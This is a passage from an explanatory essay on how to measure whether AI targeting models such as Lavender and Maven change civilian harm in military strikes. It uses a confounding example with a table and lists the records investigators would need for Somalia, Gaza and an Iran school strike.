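Marking every strike as "AI used" or "AI not used" would help but wouldn't be enough to show whether using a model changes the rate of civilian harm. Suppose a military carries out 100 strikes with a model and 100 without, and that strikes on moving vehicles harm civilians 25 percent of the time and strikes on buildings 10 percent of the time, whether or not anyone uses the model. If units use the model mostly for strikes on vehicles and strike mostly buildings without it, more of the strikes with the model will harm civilians, even though the model makes no difference.

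| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on vehicles | 80 | 20 |
| Strikes on buildings | 20 | 80 |
| Strikes that harm civilians | 22 | 13 |

The model seems to make harm about 70 percent more likely, although in this example it makes no difference. If units used the model mostly for buildings, it would seem to protect civilians. To measure the model's effect, researchers would have to compare similar targets in the same months and under the same rules of engagement. They would also have to count the strikes that happened only because a model had found the target, which a comparison of harm per strike leaves out.

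For Somalia, the most useful records would be the dates on which units at Baledogle switched the models on and off, and a list of the strikes in which a detection played a part. The government would also have to release the rules in force for each strike. Instead, Africa Command stopped giving reporters its casualty assessments in spring 2025, and IBTimes UK reports that researchers consider independent verification nearly impossible as a result.

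For Gaza, an inspector would need Lavender's scores, the orders that set the required level of certainty, and the time each officer spent on each name. The inspector would also need the sample behind the 90 percent figure and the method the military used to decide which names in it were correct. If careful investigators needed several hours to determine whether one man was correctly identified, an officer could hardly have done so in 20 seconds.

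The Minab target's file should show the date of the image, every review of the site, and whether anyone asked for vetting. Maven's logs should show what the software displayed to the person who approved the strike and whether it had changed or ranked anything in the old record. Congress may eventually get some of this information. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that a provision in the House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days to hand over the final report once it is complete. The 30 days wouldn't begin while the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.
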